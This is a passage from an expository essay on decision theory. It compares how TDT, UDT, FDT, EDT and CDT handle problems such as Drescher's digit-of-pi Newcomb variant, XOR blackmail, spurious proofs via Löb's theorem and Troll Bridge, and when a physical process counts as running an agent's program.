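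The threshold also applies only if a cooperating program would cooperate against the sheet too. If Omega stays silent whenever the report would be false, a program can cooperate on the report and defect on silence. It then gets 3 from a duplicate and 1 from the sheet, an average of 1 + 2p, while a program that always defects gets 1. One commenter had this in mind when he said he would cooperate because it wins if X is correlated with him and loses nothing otherwise. Others objected that an agent who hears the report and cooperates against a "Defect" sheet is "playing chicken with Omega". Her cooperation would make the report false, so the situation she seems to be in could only be hypothetical.

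The commenter was right that cooperating on the report loses no points against a sheet marked "Defect", because the program then never actually receives the report. But it loses 2 points against a sheet marked "Cooperate", where the program gets 3 instead of 5, and gains 2 points against a duplicate. If c is the probability of a sheet marked "Cooperate", cooperating on the report is the better policy when p is greater than c. The reason for the match therefore matters even for a program that can wait for the report.

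### A digit of pi

Drescher had raised a harder problem for timeless decision theory (TDT), a variant of the transparent Newcomb problem in which the agent sees the evidence for herself. The predictor runs an infallible simulation of the agent to find out whether she would take only the large box on seeing $1 million in it. He also picks a very large number i at random and computes whether the ith digit of pi is zero. He puts the million in the box if either the simulation one-boxes or the digit is zero, but not both.

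| | Digit is zero | Digit is not zero |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation one-boxes** | empty | full |
| **Simulation two-boxes** | full | empty |

The predictor tells the agent the value of i, but she can't compute the digit and assigns a probability of 0.1 to it being zero. She then sees the million in the box.

Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means in TDT for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that a computation depends on the agent's decision computation if, given what we already know, supposing various outputs for the decision computation lets us infer new logical facts about the other computation's output. A TDT agent uses this definition to determine what else to change when she imagines a different output for her decision computation.

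The agent who sees a full box can now reason as follows.

1. The box is full, so exactly one of the two conditions holds.
2. Suppose I one-box. Then the simulation one-boxed, so the digit is not zero.
3. Suppose I two-box. Then the simulation two-boxed, so the digit is zero.
4. The digit therefore depends on my decision.

If she wants the digit to be zero badly enough, she should two-box under TDT with this definition. Drescher calls that the wrong decision, since she has no choice about a digit of pi.

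Some commenters could not see why it was wrong, because every two-boxer who sees a full box does get a zero. Drescher replied by imagining many trials with a different agent and a different digit in each. In expectation, 1,000 agents of each kind would fare like this, sorted by what they would do on seeing a full box:

| | Box full | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 one-boxers** | 900, digit never zero | 100, digit always zero |
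| **1,000 two-boxers** | 100, digit always zero | 900, digit never zero |

A tenth of the digits are zero in both groups. The predictor fills a two-boxer's box only when the digit is zero, so two-boxers who see a million always have a zero. As with the report about X, the agent's policy affects when she gets the evidence but does not change the thing she cares about.

Schwarz and others who would take both transparent boxes can accept this and still take both for the extra $1,000, because their argument treats the digit as fixed. If taking both boxes cost the agent $1,000 instead of earning her $1,000, a causal decision theorist who saw the full box would take only that box, but an agent who followed the four steps above would still pay for a zero.

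### Wei Dai's calculation

Dai answered Drescher's problem with UDT. He wrote the situation as a program that computes the digit, runs the simulation, fills or empties the box, calls the agent and adds up the payoff. He represented a strong wish for the digit to be zero by making a zero worth 1,000,000,000. An agent who sees an empty box should take the $1,000 in the other box, so the only question left is what to do when the box is full.

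| On seeing a full box | Digit is zero (0.1) | Digit is not zero (0.9) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Take one** | 1,000,001,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,900,100 |
| **Take both** | 1,001,001,000 | 1,000 | 100,101,000 |

One-boxing is ahead by 799,100. The wish for a zero adds 100,000,000 to each row, so it does not affect the comparison, however large the prize. By contrast, an agent who follows the four steps compares 1,000,000 for one box with 1,001,001,000 for both.

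The UDT agent avoids the mistake because she does not use her input while working out what depends on her output. Even with a full box in front of her, her calculation includes the cases where the box is empty. Without the premise that the box is full, she can infer nothing about the digit from her choice. (Drescher went on to question what justifies writing the situation as that particular program.)

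### Yudkowsky's rule about outputs already computed

Yudkowsky wanted to repair TDT so that an agent could keep what she has observed. He proposed that the agent's decision controls something else only if the correlation between them arises "in a way that doesn't involve anyone already computing" the decision. Whenever a run of the agent's computation finishes somewhere in the world, she should treat the result as a physical event with physical effects. She should record whatever she learns from those effects in her causal graph, and must not turn it into a logical link between her decision and some other fact.

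In the digit problem, the predictor has already run the simulation. The simulation's result and the digit both have arrows into the contents of the box, so when the agent imagines a different decision, the simulation's result and the contents change but the digit does not. The rule also applies to the sheet of paper. Omega had to compute the agent's move before comparing it with X's, so imagining a different move changes the comparison but not the sheet.

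With the duplicate, however, the agent learns of the match by reading the code, which doesn't require either program to have been run. The rule therefore allows her to treat the duplicate's move as depending on her own.

Yudkowsky said that without a restriction like this, the agent's decision would become "correlated" with the price of fish and with whether it is raining. Suppose Omega truthfully says that either you cooperate or it is raining outside, but not both. You can then infer the weather from your move. After finding out what you would do, Omega could link your move to any fact it chose in the same way.

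Yudkowsky admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc. One point in its favour is that he devised it for the digit of pi and only later found that it also covered the match with X.

### Drescher's objections

Drescher's main objection was that the rule is circular. An agent who applies it has to know which physical facts depend on her decision before she can put them in the causal graph. But TDT uses the graph's arrows to define dependence, and she needs that definition to know which arrows to draw. The definition also concerns only relations between computations, so it doesn't cover physical objects such as a box of money.

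Yudkowsky replied by dividing the path from the decision to the box into two parts. A logical link joins the agent's decision to the simulation's result, because both are outputs of the same computation. Ordinary causal links then lead from the physical run of the simulation to the box. This avoids the circularity when the simulation is an exact copy, since the agent can recognise a copy without a general account of dependence. It helps less when the predictor uses a different program that reaches the same answer, because the agent then needs another reason to draw the logical link. Drescher asked for a full statement of the revised theory that defined each sense of "depends".

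Drescher's other objection was to an earlier form of the proposal, in which Yudkowsky suggested treating mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning differently from mathematical knowledge gained by observation. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, you learn a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. He thought this had to count as reasoning, or else TDT would make even worse errors. But suppose the predictor has simulated the universe in enough detail to prove that its laws and starting conditions lead to a million in the box, and he tells the agent about the proof while her eyes are closed. She then knows what she would have known by looking, but she has learned it from a mathematical derivation.

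The rule about outputs already computed handles this example better than the distinction between proof and observation does. A simulation of the universe detailed enough to determine what is in the box must include the predictor's simulation of the agent, so someone has computed her decision and the rule applies. The rule is harder to apply when someone proves what a program returns without running it. It is unclear whether that person has "already computed" the output, and the rule provides no test.

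### When the agent needs the inference

A commenter on Drescher's post proposed a simpler repair, in which the agent never infers one logical fact from another by way of a physical fact. She would first draw whatever conclusions she could by proof alone, add them to her graph, and then reason as CDT does.

Another commenter devised a game in which this repair does badly. The agent picks 0, 1 or 2, and a hidden computation also yields 0, 1 or 2. The payoff depends on the remainder when the sum of the two numbers is divided by 3. A remainder of 0 pays 1, a remainder of 1 pays 10 and a remainder of 2 pays 100. A perfect predictor has already worked out the agent's pick, and a display shows the remainder when the hidden number minus that pick is divided by 3.

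Suppose the display shows 0. The hidden number then equals her pick. If she expects to pick 0, she should conclude that the hidden number is 0 and that 2 would be a better pick. If she expects to pick 2, she should conclude that it is 2 and that 0 would be better. Only picking 1 is stable, and it wins her 100. She can win 100 every time by picking one more than the displayed number, or 0 if the display shows 2. If she refuses to infer anything about the hidden number from the display, she can only guess, and she averages 37 if the three hidden numbers are equally likely.

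This game shows that such inferences shouldn't be banned, but Yudkowsky's rule can still stand because it restricts only what changes when the agent imagines a different output. She may still learn from the display. If she sees 0 and expects to pick 1, she can conclude that the hidden number is 1, keep that number fixed while comparing her options, and find that picking 1 is best. However, she must start with the right expectation about her own pick. A UDT agent doesn't have this problem, since she compares whole mappings from displays to picks.

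In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent must choose red or green, and someone tells her that a simulation of her, given this same information, chose the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour she settles on, she can infer that the other one was right, so neither choice is stable. Her choice changes what she concludes about the right colour without changing which colour is right. Dai also wrote this problem as a program and found that UDT gives an answer, though the agent dies even if she follows the best policy.

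### Blackmail with an exclusive "or"

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a problem with the same structure against EDT. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate and honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. He sends it only if exactly one of these holds:

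- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving the letter

The letter arrives, and it explains all this. Should she pay?

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays on receiving the letter** | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| **Refuses on receiving the letter** | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

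An EDT agent compares the two cells in which a letter arrives. In one, she pays, has no termites and loses $1,000. In the other, she refuses, has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. A CDT agent holds the state of the house fixed and refuses, because paying can only add $1,000 to her losses. An FDT agent also refuses. Her output affects whether the predictor sends the letter but not whether there are termites, and in the table a policy of refusing is never worse and is $1,000 better when the house is sound. Soares and Levinstein say that paying would only change when the letter comes.

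The example is based on one by Soares and Fallenstein, in which an artificial agent that trades shares faces a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the agent's source code and sends a message under a similar condition. In 1,000 such situations, about four will involve a scandal, whatever the agent's policy. If the researcher predicts perfectly, an agent that pays will receive the message in the other 996 and pay each time. An agent that refuses will receive it only in the four with a scandal, and the researcher will earn nothing.

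XOR blackmail is a stronger test of EDT than the smoking lesion. In the smoking lesion, a defender of EDT can argue that the agent already feels the urge to smoke, and that once she has taken the urge into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Soares and Levinstein point out that this argument, the philosopher Ellery Eells's "tickle defense", does not help in XOR blackmail, because the predictor responds to what the agent will do and not to a desire she could notice beforehand.

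An evidential decision theorist could still correctly argue that everyone who pays after getting the letter turns out to have a sound house. Likewise, every two-boxer with a full box in Drescher's problem has a zero. An agent can reject the argument without reasoning as if the letter had never come, since a CDT agent accepts that it has arrived and still refuses to pay. The dispute over blackmail is therefore narrower than the one over transparent boxes, where CDT and UDT agree that the digit is fixed but disagree about whether to take the $1,000.

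The two problems also test different theories. TDT's first definition of dependence covers only computations, so under it the termites, a physical fact, do not depend on the agent's choice. If the predictor used a digit of pi instead of termites, and a zero meant a loss of $1,000,000, an agent using that definition would pay, as the EDT agent does.

### A match in the code that arises by luck

Yudkowsky's rule depends on how the agent learned of the match. In the *Lucky Omega Problem*, a more recent forum post, the agent learns of it from a comparison of source code, but the match is a coincidence. Omega draws a program X at random from a huge finite set, and a programmer submits a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against X. Omega honestly tells the submitted program "YES" if X has the same source code and "NO" if it doesn't, but always gives X the input "YES". The submitted program,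 a general reasoner that pursues the programmer's interests, receives "YES".

Comparing the code didn't require computing the agent's move, so Yudkowsky's rule lets her treat X's move as depending on hers. In the post, FDT recommends cooperating for much the same reason. Yet the programmer would have done better to submit a program that always defects. Suppose the agent's program, A, cooperates on "YES" and defects on "NO". With the payoffs used earlier, the two submissions score differently only when Omega draws A as X. A then gets 3, but a program that always defects gets 5, because X is A with the input "YES" and cooperates.

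The post concludes that UDT defects because it interprets UDT as telling an agent to do what the best program in its place would do, which is the counterfactual on the program. If UDT instead varies only what A returns, wherever A runs, the answer is to cooperate. On the rare occasions when X is A, both runs return the new output, so cooperating gets 3 rather than 1.

A commenter on the post traced the disagreement to whether the agent should condition on the match. The programmer would want his program to cooperate on "YES" if Omega always drew a copy of whatever he submitted, but he wants it to defect because Omega draws at random. The commenter preferred to cooperate, based on what the agent now knows, but thought only intuition could settle the matter. Another reader thought defecting was right and saw nothing strange about it. To the programmer, A in the role of X is like a sheet marked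 "Cooperate", because it cooperates whatever program he submits.

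## Why logical implication does not settle what depends on what

Each of these disputes involves a claim such as "if my program had returned 'Cooperate', X would have cooperated too". A program's output is a matter of mathematics, so the claim could be read as a logical implication. UDT seems to invite that reading, since in *Towards a New Decision Theory* the agent can ignore any program that never calls it on its input and is "logically independent" of its output. But if independence means that neither program's output implies the other's, no program is independent of any other. The argument for this has four steps.

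1. What a deterministic program returns on a given input is a mathematical fact.
2. In elementary logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Logicians call this material implication.
3. Any two true statements therefore imply each other, whatever they are about.
4. So if A and its opponent both return "Defect" on X, each of these facts implies the other.

Step 4 holds for the duplicate, but also for every other program that happens to return "Defect", including a one-line program that always defects. Implication doesn't help with the move A doesn't make either, because a false statement implies everything. "A returns 'Cooperate'" therefore implies both that the fixed opponent cooperates and that it defects.

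Stricter kinds of implication give the same result. Requiring Q to be true in every possible world where P is true doesn't help, because mathematical facts are the same in every possible world. Requiring a proof that P implies Q doesn't help either. Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, proves what any program that stops will return, because a step-by-step record of the run amounts to a proof. So PA proves both that A defects and that the fixed opponent defects, and therefore that each fact implies the other.

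Implication also doesn't show which fact depends on the other. In the comments on *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky pointed out that earthquakes cause burglar alarms to go off, although one can infer either from the other. An arrow in a causal graph shows which is the cause. Classical logic has nothing similar, since "if not P then Q", "if not Q then P" and "P or Q" are equivalent.

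### The $5 and the $10

Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If it can prove from its own code that it will not take the $10, it can prove anything about what happens if it does, including that it would get nothing. Such a statement is a spurious counterfactual. An agent that believes this statement will take the $5, so its proof that it would not take the $10 is correct.

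The following program looks sensible but makes this mistake. Its payoff is simply the amount it returns.

```
choose():
    if PA proves "if choose() = 10, the payoff is 0":
        return 5
    return 10
```

Call the statement in quotation marks Z. (The search for a proof is idealised, since it has to cover every possible proof.)

1. Suppose there is a proof of Z. The program then returns 5.
2. In that case "choose() = 10" is false, so Z is true, because a false statement implies anything.
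3. So if Z has a proof, Z is true. One can carry out this reasoning within PA, using the program's code.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that if PA proves "if Z has a proof, Z is true", then PA proves Z.

Z is therefore provable, and the program takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true, but it wrongly treats Z as information about what would happen if it took the $10.

A spurious proof can also make an option look too good. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm called proof-based UDT. For each possible outcome, from best to worst, it checks the available policies in turn and returns the first one for which PA proves "if the agent's program returns this policy, this outcome follows". Suppose it is used to evaluate a program whose only instruction is "return Low", where High, Med and Low yield 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also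 proves that if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3. If the algorithm checks Med before High, it returns Med as the best policy.

The algorithm does better when it chooses for itself, a result that Soares and Fallenstein credit to Benson-Tilsen. It adopts the policy it returns, so the "if" part of the statement it relied on is true, and the outcome follows as long as PA proves only truths. In the choice between $5 and $10, it looks for a way to get $10 first, so it takes the $10.

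This protects the agent's winnings but doesn't explain what would have happened under the policies the agent rejected. Soares and Fallenstein ask what it could mean for the program that returns Low to have "chosen" High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

Another precaution is the "chicken rule", which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. As long as its axioms are consistent, it can then never prove such a thing, and the $5 trap disappears. But the rule can still lead to a bad decision, as in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent can reason that it would then cross only if the chicken rule made it, which would require a proof that it doesn't cross. Crossing would then mean that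 PA is inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent stays off a safe bridge.

### What a limited reasoner has yet to work out

Mathematicians often learn something by proving that one statement implies another. In Yudkowsky's example, they knew that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they treated the implication as a discovery. Nobody treats "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" as a discovery, although it is equally valid as a material implication.

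His definition of dependence, which Drescher challenged with the digit of pi, is therefore relative to "our current state of non-omniscient logical knowledge". In the best case, a reasoner can infer the other computation's exact output from any output she can suppose for the agent's computation. He suggested that one might use probabilities when she can infer less.

Three people might read the code of A and the duplicate, each having worked out a different amount:

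| What the reader has worked out | What follows from supposing that A cooperates |
|---|---|
| **Neither output, nor that the programs are equivalent** | Nothing about the duplicate |
| **That the programs are equivalent, but neither output** | The duplicate cooperates |
| **That both programs defect** | Anything, because the supposition contradicts what she knows |

For the reader in the middle row, the definition usefully distinguishes the duplicate from the fixed opponent. The duplicate's move depends on A's, but the fixed opponent's does not, because its only instruction is "return Defect" and she learns nothing new about it by supposing an output for A.

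The drawback is that whether a match counts as coincidence or dependence varies with what the reader knows. The two programs don't change between rows, yet the match looks like a coincidence in the top row and like dependence in the middle row, and in the bottom row the test no longer works. That makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice, or for an agent to judge her own choice later, once she has run the code. The reader in the bottom row knows the most, yet she can no longer use the definition to say why cooperating would have been better. This counts against the reply that whoever knows more is more right.

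Extra computing power can even leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem is powerful enough to simulate the predictor before choosing. Once it knows the prediction, taking both boxes looks better by $1,000, whatever the prediction was. The predictor can work out from the agent's code, without running it, that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves box B empty. The agent could avoid this by choosing not to simulate the predictor, but it would need a reason to make that choice.

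Yudkowsky hoped to find general rules for this kind of uncertainty. Someone could examine every part of two distant calculators set to the same calculation and still not know what either would display, while being confident that they would agree. If two unreliable calculators show 17 and a third shows 18, it is reasonable to conclude that the right answer is probably 17. He took such cases to show that the unknown answer belongs in a causal graph, where it acts much like a common cause.

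One commenter doubted that anyone could draw such a graph for mathematics in general, because it would be infinite for most interesting theories and full of loops, and because it was unclear what setting one fact by hand would mean. Drescher asked why someone with a general method for mathematical counterfactuals would use it only to draw a few arrows, when it could answer the whole decision problem directly. Yudkowsky granted that in the digit-of-pi problem, the simulation's result is as fixed as the digit, and that changing either makes the model equally inconsistent.

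### Comparing code and proving equivalence

The reader in the middle row has learned that two programs return the same output without learning what that output is. She can see that the outputs are the same at a glance if the programs have the same text and input, but otherwise she may need a proof.

Suppose `f` and `g` return numbers but take too long to run. One program returns `f() + g()` and another returns `g() + f()`. The texts differ, so comparing them character by character doesn't show that the results are equal. A reader who knows that a + b = b + a for all numbers can see that the results are equal without knowing either number.

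One can prove that general fact partly by comparing code, if the definition of addition is itself a program. Let P(m, 0) = m and P(m, n + 1) = P(m, n) + 1. Now define two more functions, L(m, n) = P(m + 1, n) and R(m, n) = P(m, n + 1). Working through the definitions gives

- L(m, 0) = m + 1 and L(m, n + 1) = L(m, n) + 1
- R(m, 0) = m + 1 and R(m, n + 1) = R(m, n) + 1

The two sets of instructions are now the same apart from the name, so L and R always agree. A similar step shows that P(m, n) = P(n, m). The comparison is trivial once both functions are in this form, but someone first has to find it. The inference from matching instructions to matching results for every n is also a proof by mathematical induction.

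No general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q, ignores its result and returns "Cooperate". The new program is equivalent to the single instruction "return Cooperate" only if Q stops. A procedure that could always decide equivalence would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

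The problem remains even for programs that always stop. For any program Q, one can write another program that takes a number n, runs Q for n steps, and returns "Defect" if Q has stopped by then and "Cooperate" if it hasn't. This new program always stops, but it cooperates on every input only if Q never stops.

If both programs are certain to stop and only one input matters, an outsider can run them to check whether their outputs match. That doesn't help the agent much, because one of the programs is her own, and finding out what it returns would put her in the bottom row of the table. To treat the duplicate's move as depending on hers, she needs to prove that the outputs match without first establishing what they are. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a UDT agent would recognise its own algorithm in an opponent written in another programming language, or in one whose author had disguised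 the code. Some agents will find a proof in such cases and others won't, and no agent can find one in every case where the programs match.

### Drescher's two world programs

UDT appears to avoid these difficulties because its problem descriptions already show where the agent's program runs. Drescher questioned this after Dai solved the digit-of-pi problem by writing it as a world program, a program that describes the whole situation and calculates the payoff. He asked what justifies putting the agent's program, S, in two places in the world program for the ordinary transparent Newcomb problem.

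```
world_1():
    if predict(S, "full") == "one box":
        return payout("full", S("full"))
    return payout("empty", S("empty"))

world_2():
    if predict(S1, "full") == "one box":
        return payout("full", S("full"))
    return payout("empty", S("empty"))
```

In `world_2`, the predictor examines S1, a constant. S1 is in fact the same as S, but the agent doesn't change it when she imagines S returning something else. Drescher allowed for a world program with each possible prediction. If S takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, the payoffs are:

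| S's output on "full" | `world_1` | `world_2`, S1 one-boxes | `world_2`, S1 two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One box** | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| **Both boxes** | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The actual outcome is the same under both descriptions. If S is a one-boxer, so is S1, and the agent gets $1,000,000 under either description. If both are two-boxers, she gets $1,000. But one-boxing is the better choice under `world_1`, while two-boxing is the better choice under `world_2`, where it is never worse and is $1,000 better if S1 one-boxes. In `world_2`, the prediction stays the same when the agent's output changes, as a causal decision theorist would claim.

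Drescher thought that `world_1` was the right description but complained that UDT had not explained why. A decision theory is supposed to determine what depends on the agent's choice, and someone who writes S in both places has already answered that question.

Dai replied that S, the code of the UDT agent, is also a constant. A real agent would start out caring about all possible world programs, then use its memories and observations to find out which call S. In the puzzles, one assumes that Omega has already given the agent good reason to believe the description.

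If the agent can prove that S and S1 return the same output, it can count S1's output as a logical consequence of its own, and so favour one-boxing in `world_2` too. But "logical consequence" can't mean material implication here, because every true statement about programs would then count as a consequence of the agent's output. Dai's theory leaves working out the consequences to what he calls a mathematical intuition module, which estimates how programs would run if S returned a given output. Drescher asks what would make those estimates correct.

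Another commenter argued that the world program is part of the problem, not the analysis, so if two translations of a problem give different payoffs for some output of S, the original description must have been incomplete. Drescher answered that the physical description was complete and the solution was underspecified. The translations differ only over outputs that S doesn't produce, and he held that the decision theory has to supply those counterfactuals. The commenter then objected that if the player can choose S while S1 stays fixed, `world_2` describes a predictor who simulates someone other than the player.

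That last objection works if "choosing S" means submitting a program. A predictor who reads whatever program the player submits would also have read a replacement, so `world_1` is correct. Replacing the program would leave the duplicate unchanged, so the duplicate belongs in the description as a constant. The physical facts can therefore settle where to write S if we vary the program, but not if we vary its output, because no physical change would make the same code return something else.

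### Conditionals with an impossible "if"

FDT uses counterpossibles, conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible, such as "if this program returned 8" when the program provably returns 7. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that FDT often doesn't need them and that they are manageable when it does. He accepts CDT but grants FDT's verdicts on the standard problems for the sake of argument.

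Kocurek starts by noting that "my decision algorithm" is ambiguous. It can refer to the particular function that the agent in fact uses, which couldn't have had other outputs. It can also mean whichever algorithm she uses, just as "the winning number" means whichever number wins. If 7 won, the winning number could still have been 8, even though the number 7 couldn't have been. On the second reading, "if my algorithm recommended one-boxing" describes an ordinary possibility in which she uses a different algorithm. He thinks this reading is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

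The second reading suits people, who rarely know which algorithm they use. The two readings are equivalent only for an agent who is certain that she would still be using this function even if it, or whatever algorithm she used, recommended something else. Kocurek calls this condition Counterfactual Robustness and thinks it rarely holds for humans but could hold for artificial agents with access to their own source code.

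Programs that can read their own code are therefore the hard case. The second reading also doesn't clearly give FDT's answer against the duplicate, because, as with FDT′, an analysis can hold fixed either the similarity between the two programs or the duplicate's code, and the phrase "my decision algorithm" doesn't determine which.

Kocurek points to several existing accounts of counterpossibles for cases where they are unavoidable. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to ours, and others extend causal models to include mathematical facts. Schwarz worries that probabilities might break down under an impossible supposition. If an agent supposes that A is both true and false, she seems to give probability 1 to both A and not-A, although the two probabilities should add up to 1.

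Kocurek answers by distinguishing the agent's "not" from the theorist's. The agent, under her strange supposition, may use "not" so that A and not-A can both be true. The theorist describing her beliefs still uses the ordinary "not", and in that language the probabilities add up correctly. Kocurek treats counterpossible reasoning in general as a shift in what words or symbols mean. To evaluate "if this program returned 8", one looks for interpretations on which "this program returned 8" is true, then checks what else is true on them.

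Kocurek acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory, because there are a vast number of interpretations and only some are reasonable in a given context. This brings back Drescher's problem. On one interpretation, S and S1 both take on the new meaning, so the prediction changes along with the choice. On another, only S does, and the prediction stays the same. An agent needs a reason to prefer the first, and having the same code is a reason only if one already thinks that outputs of the same code should vary together. Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might learn from experience which models of counterpossibles earn them the most. That might produce useful habits, but an agent playing repeatedly against a duplicate would never see a case where the two moves differ.

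### Giving up the impossible supposition

One way to avoid counterpossibles is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if a program had returned something else. On this view, usually called counterfactual nonrealism, there is only the agent's uncertainty about its own action. The agent can use conditionals such as "if I take the $10, I get $10" while it is uncertain, and has no use for them afterwards. Proof-based UDT works roughly like this. The view has the problems already described, because its conditionals change with the agent's knowledge, and a premature proof about the agent's own action can mislead it. A variant replaces implication with conditional probabilities that the agent treats as basic, so that they can exist even for an action it is certain not to take. Its proponents claim that this variant can handle both the $5 trap and Troll Bridge.

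Another proposal, policy-dependent source code, keeps counterfactuals but lets the agent's source code differ in them. Suppose a robot reads its own source code, K, and then goes left. Later it runs K and finds that K returns "left". It wonders what would have happened if it had gone right. If it holds K fixed, it has to imagine K returning something that K cannot return. According to the proposal, holding K fixed is a mistake, because the same code cannot follow two different policies. A robot that went right in those circumstances would have had different code, and would have found different code when it looked.

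Every situation the robot imagines is now logically possible. The proposal also removes the $5 trap. A proof that K takes the $5 implies nothing about a situation where the agent takes the $10, because the agent there isn't running K. But the counterfactual requires a different past. If the robot had different code, its programmers must have written something different, and something must have led them to do so.

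One objection is that many programs would have gone right, and the proposal doesn't say which to imagine. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. A natural candidate, which Pearl's methods for causal models also suggest, is a program exactly like K except for its output in this one situation.

A more serious objection is that the imagined world might differ from the real one in irrelevant ways. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always paid $10 while going right has paid $5. Its program now reliably goes left. The most likely world in which its program goes right despite that experience may be one where programmers built it that way, perhaps because going right usually pays $100. The agent might then go right because of a payoff that exists only in the imagined world.

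The critic who raised this objection sketched how it could keep happening. In the critic's example, each program goes right whenever its share of right turns falls below a threshold, which differs from program to program. If a tenth of the worlds containing such programs are very rich, then by the time the share falls to about one in ten, the agent is likely to imagine a rich world whose program goes right at that point. The agent then goes right too, and may never learn to go left more than about 90% of the time. The critic admitted that this was speculative, since nobody had specified in detail how such an agent would reason.

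The proposal's defender replied that holding the code fixed is stranger, because it requires imagining that a program built to get the most money correctly calculates that $5 is more than $10. It is easier to imagine that the program has a different goal, or isn't built to maximise anything. The defender compared the difficulty to the smoking lesion problem, because the agent treats what kind of agent it is as a consequence of its policy. The defender also conceded that the theory was unfinished.

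Against a duplicate, the proposal makes the answer depend on where the code came from. If one programmer wrote a file and ran it on two machines, different code on the agent's machine means that the programmer wrote a different file, so the opponent changes too and cooperating has the higher payoff. If two programmers independently wrote identical programs, only the agent's program changes, and defecting has the higher payoff. FDT recommends cooperating in both cases. A defender of the proposal could look further back and imagine a change in whatever led both programmers to the same program, but the proposal has no rule yet for how far back to go.

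## When another process counts as running the agent's program

Under FDT, an opponent's behaviour may depend on the agent's output if the opponent computes what she computes. If both are programs stored as files, anyone can compare them line by line, but a predictor who works with pencil and paper has no file to compare, and neither does a brother who grew up in the same house as the agent. FDT therefore needs an account of when a physical process carries out a particular computation, and some philosophers doubt that any account will pick out the right processes.

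### Labelling a rock

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system runs every finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule that gives the next state for each one. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it. One example pairs an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, with a rock that sits on a table from 12:00 to 12:07.

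1. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps altering it.
2. Let s1 be the set of all the physical states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. No physical state belongs to two of these sets.
3. Label s1, s3, s5 and s7 "A", and label s2, s4 and s6 "B".
4. Under these labels the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does.

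Similar labels would match the rock to any other sequence. The philosopher Shagrir mentions a related claim by John Searle, who argued that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

If a process ran the agent's program whenever its states could be labelled as the program's steps, a sheet of paper marked "Defect" would run it too. The sheet's atoms keep moving, so someone who knew every step of the agent's run could pair each step with a moment in the sheet's history. The sheet would then count as a duplicate of the agent, and an FDT agent would have to cooperate with it even though its move is fixed.

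Chalmers replies that a system implements an automaton only if it would go from each state to the right next state, however it came to be in that state. The rock fails this condition in two ways. If the room had been slightly warmer, the rock might have gone into states that have no label. Putnam's labels also match the rock to only one run of the automaton, and most automata have states that a given run never visits.

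Chalmers then shows that his condition is still too easy to meet. An automaton without inputs only follows fixed chains of states. An object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where it is set can reproduce all of these chains, one for each dial setting, so it implements every such automaton. Inputs make this harder, because the system must be one that would have responded correctly to inputs it never received. But an object that also keeps a distinct record of each input implements any automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. For example, such an object that always prints zero would count as running a program that tests each number for primality and then prints zero regardless of the result.

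He therefore turns to automata whose states have many parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, the regions must be able to vary independently, and they must affect one another as the program's rules require. For a complex program, very few physical systems will qualify.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on the claim, weaker than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system goes through the trace of a given automaton as it executes a program. The dispute is about minds, and a trace may matter there if experience depends only on what actually happens. The claim is less of a threat to decision theory, because an agent comparing two outputs needs to know what the other process would do in each case, and a trace contains only one output.

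Chalmers's condition concerns what a process would do on a *different input*, which one can often test by supplying that input. FDT involves supposing that the program gives a different output on the *same* input. Chalmers's condition can help show that an opponent runs the agent's program, but a causal decision theorist can accept this and still hold the opponent's move fixed.

### Recordings, tables and accidents

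Suppose the agent's program defects on X but returns other moves on some other inputs. Each of these opponents also defects on X:

| Where the opponent's move comes from | Matches her program on other inputs? | Depends on her function, under FDT? |
|---|---|---|
| **A sheet marked "Defect"** | No | No |
| **A recording of her program's earlier run on X** | No | Yes |
| **A table someone filled in by running her program on every input** | Yes | Yes |
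| **A table someone filled in by tossing coins, which happens to match** | Yes | Doubtful |
| **A working copy of her program that formed by chance** | Yes | Yes |

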